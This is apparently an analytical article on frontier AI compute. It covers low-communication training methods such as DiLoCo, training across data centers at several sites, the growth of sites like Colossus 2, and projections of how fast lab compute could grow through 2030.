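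The table compares ordinary data-parallel training with these methods. The DiLoCo rows come from *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For the text scores, higher is better.

| Test | Measure | Ordinary training | Less communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 2 workers, exchange every 128 steps | perplexity | 34.13 | 35.35 |
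| DiLoCo, 2 workers, every 512 steps | perplexity | 34.13 | 36.37 |
| DiLoCo, 4 workers, every 128 steps | perplexity | 34.12 | 33.33 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | text score | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens | text score | 64.5 | 64.9 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | text score | 70.1 | 69.8 |

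The losses are small, and in two rows the method that communicates less did better, so some of the differences are probably noise. Waiting 512 steps between exchanges does seem to hurt performance, and adding learners can too. When Douillard and colleagues went from eight learners to 16 with a small model, the text score held steady but the average on image tests fell from 37.6 to 33.6. They expect larger models and more training data to reduce this loss.

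Estimates of the traffic saved are uncertain. The 2025 study lists 200,000 gigabytes of traffic for ordinary training and 94 for DiLoCo with two workers, a 2,100-fold reduction. Exchanging the same amount of data once every 128 steps instead of at every step should reduce traffic only 128-fold, so the study presumably counts the baseline differently. Douillard and colleagues report that their method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

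Compressing the changes also reduces the bandwidth needed. In the Google tests, sending them in four bits instead of 16 raised the error on held-out data by only 0.09%, but two bits raised it by 32%. If the 80-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example could exchange one of 24 fragments per step in four bits, it would need about 5 Tbps, a tenth of what one fiber pair carries.

Google DeepMind (2026) also reports using the method over real distances, to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At 16 bits, sending the full gradients once would take 38 to 96 seconds, while sending one of 24 fragments would take only 1.6 to 4 seconds. Training was about as fast as with all the learners in one place, while ordinary data-parallel training over the same links was more than ten times slower. Douillard and colleagues call this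 comparison "somewhat contrived" because they made no effort to get more bandwidth.

Two later methods try to keep chips from waiting during an exchange. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact agreement among sites with approximate mixing. In tests on models of up to a billion parameters, its training progress was similar to DiLoCo's. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) keeps two versions of the model at each site. The chips train one version while the sites exchange changes to the other, and then the two swap roles. This lets training continue during the exchange without using stale updates. LACCO beat other methods that overlap training and exchange, but the largest model tested had half a billion parameters and was trained on 16 workers.

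These tests are far below frontier scale. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that estimate, the 5-billion-parameter test used about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/17,000 of what Grok 4 took. Independent participants have reportedly pretrained a larger model over the internet, the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B, but it has only about a thousandth as many parameters as the model in the 10 GW design. The Google results improve with scale, which is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the trend continues up to frontier scale.

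Large companies may not need methods that reduce communication between sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes training across large companies' linked gigawatt sites from training over the public internet. Training over the public internet depends on reducing communication, because an enterprise connection of 10 gigabits per second can send the gradients of only about 560 million parameters each second. A company with private fiber can keep using ordinary synchronous training and avoid the risk that reduced communication will make the model worse.

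### What companies have done so far

Google has the longest public record of training models across several sites. It trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, though Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 among buildings. Epoch AI suspects it used only two to four, close together and perhaps on one campus, so Gemini 2.5 is weak evidence about training over long distances.

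When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it had trained the model in several data centers at once, but it did not say how far apart they were. That May, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Nvidia's run was a test of the method, and current frontier runs use much more computing.

Microsoft has made the most explicit commitment to training across sites. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network, the AI WAN, which connects the Fairwater sites with each other and with older AI supercomputers. Microsoft says the network is needed because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* adds that land and power made it necessary to spread the work, and that the sites should finish in weeks jobs that would otherwise take months.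 In the same article, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, says that training has to work across regions and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet".

These statements describe the network's purpose. Microsoft has not said that it has completed a large training run across both Fairwaters, or how much slower one would be than a run at a single site. It says it added 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. If it counts each strand separately, as network operators usually do, that much fiber would fit into about 420 miles of standard 288-strand cable. In that case, we can infer little from the figure about how many sites have fast links.

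Microsoft's spending is stronger evidence that it takes training across sites seriously. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers, and that Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have worked out how to train across several of them. $10 billion is about 24 times the cost of the whole network in Epoch AI's design. The deals may also cover ordinary cloud traffic, but connecting sites could well cost more than the design suggests.

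Reported delays between SpaceX's Colossus 1 and its other data centers suggest that sites need more than proximity to train one model across them. If the delays are mainly between Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which are both in Memphis, the network itself or the mixture of chips is a more likely cause than distance.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

After pretraining, labs improve models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the lab adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is a form of inference and can use much of the compute.

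A site that only produces attempts needs a recent copy of the model and sends back text instead of exchanging gradients. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes only a few tens of kilobytes. Sending out a new 80-terabyte copy of the model every ten minutes would need about 1.1 Tbps, compared with 237 Tbps for exchanging gradients at every step. The sites also don't have to wait for each other, since a slow one just contributes fewer attempts.

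The attempts come from slightly outdated copies of the model, though, and can be less useful if the copies are too old. The chips that update the parameters also still have to exchange gradients, so a lab would probably keep them at one site. But the more of its training compute a lab uses to produce attempts, the less it needs all its chips in one place. Generating synthetic training data, another growing use of compute, is just as easy to spread across sites.

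### How much of a lab's compute goes to final training runs?

A lab's largest cluster matters most for the final training runs that produce the models it releases. These runs seem to use a minority of the lab's compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $2 billion was for inference. Most of the rest went to research and experiments rather than final runs of released models.

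Experiments are usually much smaller than final runs, so most fit at one site and can run wherever chips are free. Inference is even easier to divide between sites, because a user's request needs at most a few racks.

A theoretical estimate gives training a larger share. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI argued that a lab should use about as much compute to train its models as to serve them. If training compute grows fourfold a year, about 80% of the fleet should be training new models, apparently because users are still being served by models that took a quarter as much compute to train. The estimate may still be consistent with the OpenAI figures, since its "training" can include the experiments that lead to a final run. It also assumes that labs divide compute evenly between training and serving a model, which they may not do.

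Neither figure is recent, and inference probably takes a larger share now. Anthropic, for example, has used both its Trainium2 chips and Colossus 1 mainly for inference. A lab that uses its chips this way can put much of its new capacity at separate sites without a fast link between them.

### What a single large cluster is still worth

The largest sites can already handle very large runs alone. At 40% utilization in FP8, OpenAI's Abilene campus could complete a run five times the size of Grok 4 in about 36 days. Oracle says OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra there, and that run did not obviously require a second campus. A run 25 times the size of Grok 4 would take six months at Abilene, which would make training across several sites much more attractive.

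Adding the 450,000 H100-equivalents at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to the 769,000 at its Fairwater site in Atlanta would make a training run about 50% faster than at Atlanta alone, even if it lost 5% to communication. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that by 2030 a single US campus could supply 1 to 5 GW for a training run, and a network of sites 2 to 45 GW. The 45 GW figure depends on very optimistic assumptions about the power supply.

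Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get one. Long links add points of failure, and the software for saving and restarting a run becomes more complicated. A single site can also run any training method, including any future one that needs more communication than distant sites can handle. Reliability could eventually favor spreading out, because with Decoupled DiLoCo a failure stops only one learner. In simulations with 1.2 million chips, the method kept 88% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can adjust to failures. Those percentages depend on an arbitrarily chosen failure rate of once a year per chip.

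Keeping all the chips at one site is therefore an advantage, but probably a modest one for a company that can build fast links between sites. If OpenAI had added 600 megawatts beside its Abilene cluster, it would have avoided a long-distance network and perhaps a 5% slowdown on its largest runs. Opening another site eight months sooner, or getting 1.8 times as much compute from each megawatt, is worth considerably more.

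## How fast will frontier compute grow?

Eight months matter a great deal to an AI lab because frontier compute grows between 2.5-fold and fivefold a year, depending on the measure. The higher rates can't last, because the largest sites, labs and training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a rising share of it. That share can't exceed 100%, so unless chip supply starts growing faster, their growth will eventually have to slow to the rate at which supply grows.

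### Four growth rates

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of AI chips sold worldwide | 2.5 times | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Largest single site | 3.3 times | 7 months | August 2024 to June 2026 |
| One lab's total compute (OpenAI) | about 4 times | 6 months | 2023 to 2025 |
| Largest training run | about 5 times | 5 months | since 2020, with few data after early 2025 |

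The figure for chips counts only new sales. Epoch AI found that the compute sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when buyers rushed to get H100s after ChatGPT's release, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. If sales grow at a steady rate, the world's total stock eventually grows at the same rate. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year goes back to 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge.

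Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the successive records for the largest site. With so few records, errors in their size or date can change the result. In 1,000 simulations with randomly altered data, 90% of the estimated growth rates fell between 2.3× and 5.1× per year. Dropping the doubtful record for Meta's Prometheus and adding the two later ones at Colossus 2 gives about 3.4× per year, so the second half of 2026 has hardly changed the trend.

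OpenAI has published better data on its total compute than other labs have. It had 0.2 GW of data-center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures to roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's power capacity about tripled each year, while its compute grew about fourfold because its chips also improved.

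Outsiders have mainly spending figures for 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and Epoch AI estimates that its spending grows fourfold a year. Google DeepMind's growth is much harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips between the lab, cloud customers and other uses.

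The compute of the largest training run is the least certain of the four for 2026, because labs rarely publish the compute behind closed models. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from four to six. The largest run of known size is still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If compute kept growing fivefold a year after that, the largest run would be about 6.5 times as large by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

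OpenAI had enough hardware for such a run. Its Abilene campus, where Oracle says OpenAI trained the model, had about 255,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026 and 510,000 by the summer. A 100-day run in FP8 at 40% utilization would have used 3.5 times as much compute as Grok 4 with the early-2026 hardware, and seven times as much with the summer hardware. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many of those chips it used or for how long, so we can't tell whether the fivefold trend continued.

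### More power or better chips?

A site's compute can grow through more power and more performance per watt. SpaceXAI's Memphis sites are useful for separating the two because the company disclosed many of its chip types and counts. The table combines the first phase of Colossus 1 with Epoch AI's later estimates for that site, from *Colossus 1*, and for Colossus 2.

| | Colossus 1, September 2024 | Colossus 1, June 2026 | Colossus 2, November 2026 |
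|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hopper | Hopper and some Blackwell | Blackwell |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 276,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Power | about 140 MW | 340 MW | 1,246 MW |
| H100-equivalents per MW | about 710 | 810 | 1,180 |

Compute grew 14.8-fold from the first phase of Colossus 1 to Colossus 2 in November 2026, as power grew 8.9-fold and performance per watt grew 1.66-fold. That is 3.9 doublings of compute. SpaceXAI got 3.2 of them, about four fifths, by connecting more power, and the other 0.7 from better chips.

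The new generation of chips still made a large difference. At the efficiency of the first phase, 1,246 MW of Hopper chips would provide about 890,000 H100-equivalents. Blackwell's higher efficiency adds another 585,000, or 40% of the site's current total. The gain per watt is smaller compared with Colossus 1 today, at 1.46-fold, because that site already contains some Blackwell chips.

The accuracy of these figures depends on the chip counts. SpaceXAI's disclosures account for at least 440,000 Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 by June, or 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, which equals Epoch AI's August estimate for the site. Cleanview counts roughly 550,000 chips, or 1.39 million H100-equivalents, which is between Epoch AI's August and November estimates. The power figures are less certain than the chip counts, and the 140 MW for the first phase may include some cooling, in which case the table slightly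 overstates the gain from Blackwell.

From Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, power grew 2.65-fold per year and performance per watt grew 1.25-fold per year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power of leading systems had doubled each year, while their performance per watt had grown 1.34-fold. SpaceXAI therefore added power unusually fast, while its performance per watt improved at about the usual rate.

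### Will the record stall in 2027?

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that no site would have much more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and Google's Goodnight site to set the next record in October 2027. The gap between those records would be 15 months, while no earlier gap on the list had lasted six months. Epoch AI expected the record to return to trend around the start of 2028, with the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion.

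The table compares the trend with the June projection and with what Epoch AI has estimated since.

| Date | Trend | June 2026 projection | Later estimate or projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 2026 | 1.5 million | 1.1 million | 1.5 million |
| End of March 2027 | 2.2 million | 1.1 million | 1.8 million |
| End of September 2027 | 3.9 million | 1.1 million | 1.8 million |
| Start of 2028 | 5.3 million | 3.7 million | 4.1 million |

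The prediction has so far held in the narrow sense that no other site has overtaken Colossus 2. But Colossus 2 grew by a third, which kept the record on trend through November. In August, Epoch AI projected that the site would reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027. If it does and then stops growing, the record will not rise for about seven months, instead of 15.

"Return to trend" also overstates what comes next. The June projection gives Hyperion 3.7 million H100-equivalents, which is 30% below the trend line and around the bottom of the 90% prediction interval. QTS already seems to be behind schedule. The stall could matter for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calculated in late 2025 that, on trend, the largest training run in late 2027 could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. No single site is due to have that many before QTS in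 mid-November 2027.

#### What causes the gap

Labs don't appear to be holding back until Rubin arrives, which would probably lead to weak sales of older chips or leave finished buildings empty. Blackwell is selling well. Rubin made up less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue in its first quarter of production shipments, and the newest part of Colossus 2 appears to use Blackwell. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in chip sales has slowed, perhaps because of a lull between generations, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Google's supply shows no such lull, since according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with twice as much total compute.

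The time needed to build very large sites explains more of the gap. The first recorded construction step was in December 2024 at Hyperion, January 2025 at QTS and May 2025 at Goodnight. Each site would take between 28 and 36 months from that step to reach the record. Colossus 2 took about 16 months from the start of land clearing. Its owner didn't wait for a grid connection, and Cleanview reports that the site still has no utility power. The slower sites may be waiting for electricity, buildings or both, and the construction dates alone can't show which.

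Part of the gap was probably only apparent, because expansions become visible later than new campuses do. Epoch AI warned that existing sites might expand, and Colossus 2 did. Another expansion could fill the remaining seven months of the gap, although Epoch AI reviewed the known candidates and thought growth above the trend was unlikely through 2028.

New chips matter more for the size of the increase that ends the gap. Hyperion is due to have 2.25 times as much compute as Colossus 2 should have by early 2027, with only 7% more power (1,632 MW). If Hyperion used Blackwell chips at the efficiency of Colossus 2, it would have about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, barely enough to set a record. The next big increase in site compute therefore comes almost entirely from better chips, whereas the last one came mostly from more power.

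Current plans suggest that the physical growth of sites will slow. The power of the largest site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would rise from 1.25 GW now to about 7 GW at the end of 2028, but the largest site planned for that year in Epoch AI's data has 2.3 GW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects slower growth, with a 9 GW system by June 2030. Even that is faster than OpenAI's plans for Ohio, where the campus would reach 8 GW only in 2032. Companies may still enlarge their plans for 2028, but they have little time left to start very large new projects.

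### The case for a slowdown

Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in September 2025, argued that compute growth slows as projects get larger. Investors don't know what AI will earn, so they won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They are more likely to fund a smaller one, see what it earns and then decide on the next. But the lead time, from planning a model to releasing it, grows with each expansion because the lab runs into a different obstacle at each scale.

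| What the lab has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Greatly expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

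Edelman and Ho's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. When they wrote, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but they estimated that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

The delay is so long because it accumulates. A simple rule gives nearly the same date: growth that takes one year today takes an extra *a* years for every tenfold increase already made. If compute now grows by a factor *g* each year, the time needed for *x* tenfold increases is

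t = (x + a × x² ÷ 2) ÷ log₁₀ g

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion requires 1.82 tenfold increases. With g = 2.2, this growth takes 5.3 years if lead times stay the same (a = 0) and about ten years if a = 1.

The article itself leaves the value of *a* uncertain. Its main estimate is a year, but a caveat near the end gives eight months as the estimate and four months as plausible. By the same rule, eight months would put the trillion-dollar date in about 2034, and four months would put it in about 2032. Both dates are later than the trend, but the slowdown at four months is much milder than the headline suggests.

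OpenAI's plans for 2026 don't fit the forecast well, since its spending was due to triple, faster than the growth rate the article started from. But one year is a weak test, because when the article came out, companies had already planned much of the capacity that opened in 2026.

#### Running out of other people's chips

Chip supply also limits growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of the rest went to other companies and to uses such as recommending posts and advertisements. The two labs' compute can grow faster than the industry's total only until they are using most of what is available.

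In Epoch AI's illustration, the labs start with a combined 20% of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples each year and the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the world's compute instead grows 2.6-fold a year, a more recent figure, they would reach 80% in a little over three years, around the beginning of 2029. After that, fourfold annual growth would require companies to more than double their spending on AI hardware and buildings every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

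This seems a stronger argument for a slowdown than the argument from lead times, because it depends on a limit that no lab can avoid by building faster. The timing of the limit is much less certain, because growth at other frontier labs would use up the available share sooner, while faster growth in chip production would postpone the limit.

#### Slow ramps and the length of training runs

Chip generations could also make growth uneven around 2028. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of notes about AI, Nesov observes that a new Nvidia system takes about two years to go from launch to deployment at gigawatt scale. The GB200, for example, came out in 2024, but gigawatt sites full of it appeared only in 2026. On that basis, he expected there to be enough Rubin Ultra racks to serve models with tens of trillions of parameters in late 2028 or 2029. The reported delay to the Kyber rack would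 push that date back.

Nesov's observation implies a later jump in frontier compute more than permanently slower growth. It applies mainly to labs that depend on Nvidia. He expected Google DeepMind and Anthropic to get a gigawatt of Google's Ironwood TPUs in 2026, and those chips have large scale-up domains.

Training runs have been getting longer, which has increased their compute about 1.4-fold a year, but this should also reach its limit around 2027. The compute used in the largest run would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, even if labs kept adding chips at the same rate and using them as well as before.

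### Reasons growth may continue

The lead times in the table are for typical projects, and a company in a hurry can beat them. xAI got Colossus 1 running in 122 days, and Colossus 2 had its first chips about eight months after land clearing began. Edelman and Ho accept that more money, political pressure or earlier permits could shorten the wait. They still expect lead times to lengthen, because building a power plant or a chip factory takes longer than filling an empty building.

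A lab can also avoid some of the delay by using many moderate-sized sites. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five data centers that Fluidstack, a cloud company, will lease for Anthropic. They range from 168 to 430 MW, so none is near the record, but together they have 1,428 MW of IT power, more than Colossus 2 has now. Several developers are working on them at the same time, using grid connections and permits they already had. Labs can probably train across sites, so slower growth of the largest campus need not slow the growth of a lab's total compute or largest training run as much.

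The financing of Anthropic's expansion is evidence that investors will fund compute before they see results. The company announced its plans in November 2025, when it had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue. Investors then lent nearly $50 billion for the chips and buildings, much of it before revenue jumped in 2026. They lent $4.5 billion of that without a guarantee from Broadcom, the chip supplier, but charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part.

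This example covers only one lab, in a very good year. Broadcom and Google guaranteed much of the debt, and lenders release the money for the chips in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. The staging protects lenders against missing hardware more than against disappointing revenue. If AI revenue stalled, lenders could become more cautious about the next project long before Anthropic missed a payment.

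So far revenue has risen faster than spending on compute. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. If that growth lasted, the labs could pay for much larger expansions without persuading investors to take more risk. But the extra revenue would not increase the supply of chips in the short term, and the two labs could just bid up the price.

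Labs could also keep their largest runs growing by giving those runs a larger share of their chips. Edelman and Ho thought this could sustain fivefold annual growth for another one or two years. Suppose a lab's largest run uses 15% of its chips, and its stock of chips triples each year. If the run grew fivefold each year, its share would rise to 25% after one year, 42% after two and 69% after three. Few labs could spare that much, because they also need chips for research and customers.

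Epoch AI reports that customer demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. It also finds that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Better inference hardware could free some chips for training, but only if customers don't use up the extra capacity.

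### Six paths to 2030

The following comparison uses OpenAI's total compute, which forecasts cited by Epoch AI put at 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026. It starts from the midpoint, 5.5 GW, and from 6.8 million H100-equivalents, four times the figure for a year earlier. It assumes that performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.4 each year.

| What happens after 2026 | Growth by the end of 2030 | Average per year | H100-equivalents | Power |
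|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold growth continues | 256 times | 4.0 times | 1.7 billion | 370 GW |
| New chips come a year late, and the lab fills its sites with older ones | 183 times | 3.7 times | 1.2 billion | 370 GW |
| New chips come a year late, and the lab postpones its sites | 64 times | 2.8 times | 440 million | 130 GW |
| Each tenfold increase adds 4 months of lead time | 70 times | 2.9 times | 470 million | 100 GW |
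| Each tenfold increase adds a year of lead time | 26 times | 2.3 times | 180 million | 37 GW |
| The lab grows as fast as the world's stock of chips | 46 times | 2.6 times | 310 million | 65 GW |

It is implausible that a single lab's compute will keep growing fourfold a year through 2030. At the end of 2025, the world's working AI chips were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. If that stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it will reach 1.9 billion by the end of 2030, and OpenAI would need about 90% of it to sustain fourfold growth. OpenAI would also need 370 GW of power, while current trends point to 100 GW for all AI in the United States.

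How much compute a lab loses when a chip generation is late depends mostly on how the lab responds. If it keeps opening sites and fills them with older chips, it ends up with 1.4 times less compute than if it had stayed on trend. If it postpones every site by a year, it ends up with four times less. Routinely leaving sites unbuilt until the next chip arrives would therefore greatly reduce a lab's compute. When OpenAI declined the Abilene expansion, it instead moved the capacity to other sites, at least one of which should open sooner.

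Over a long period, lengthening lead times hold a lab back more than a late chip does, because a late chip reduces its compute by a fixed factor, while slower growth widens the gap every year. If lead times lengthened by a year for each tenfold increase in compute, OpenAI's compute would grow more slowly than the world's chip supply, and it would lose share to others. That is possible but seems pessimistic for a company that can rent from many suppliers at once. Growth of 2.5 to 3 times a year looks more plausible for the rest of the decade, with faster growth at first while the leading labs can still increase their share.

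### What slower growth would do to AI progress

Edelman and Ho expect slower compute growth to slow AI progress, because training runs would be smaller and labs would have less compute for experiments, so they would find fewer ways to use their chips better. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop, since companies would keep adding and improving chips even if their spending stayed flat. Neither article gives a revised date for any particular capability.

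Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. If capability depends on compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, fivefold annual growth in training compute gives a combined improvement of roughly 15 times a year. If compute growth halved to 2.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the combined improvement would be roughly 7.5 times a year, and progress that now takes 12 months would take about 16.

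If fewer experiments also cut algorithmic progress from threefold to twofold a year, the same improvement would take about 20 months. Pausing training for safety reasons, as OpenAI did in 2026, would add to these times even if chips and power were plentiful. The calculation also assumes that AI systems don't speed up research. If they do, algorithms could improve faster while compute growth slows, which would shorten the delay.
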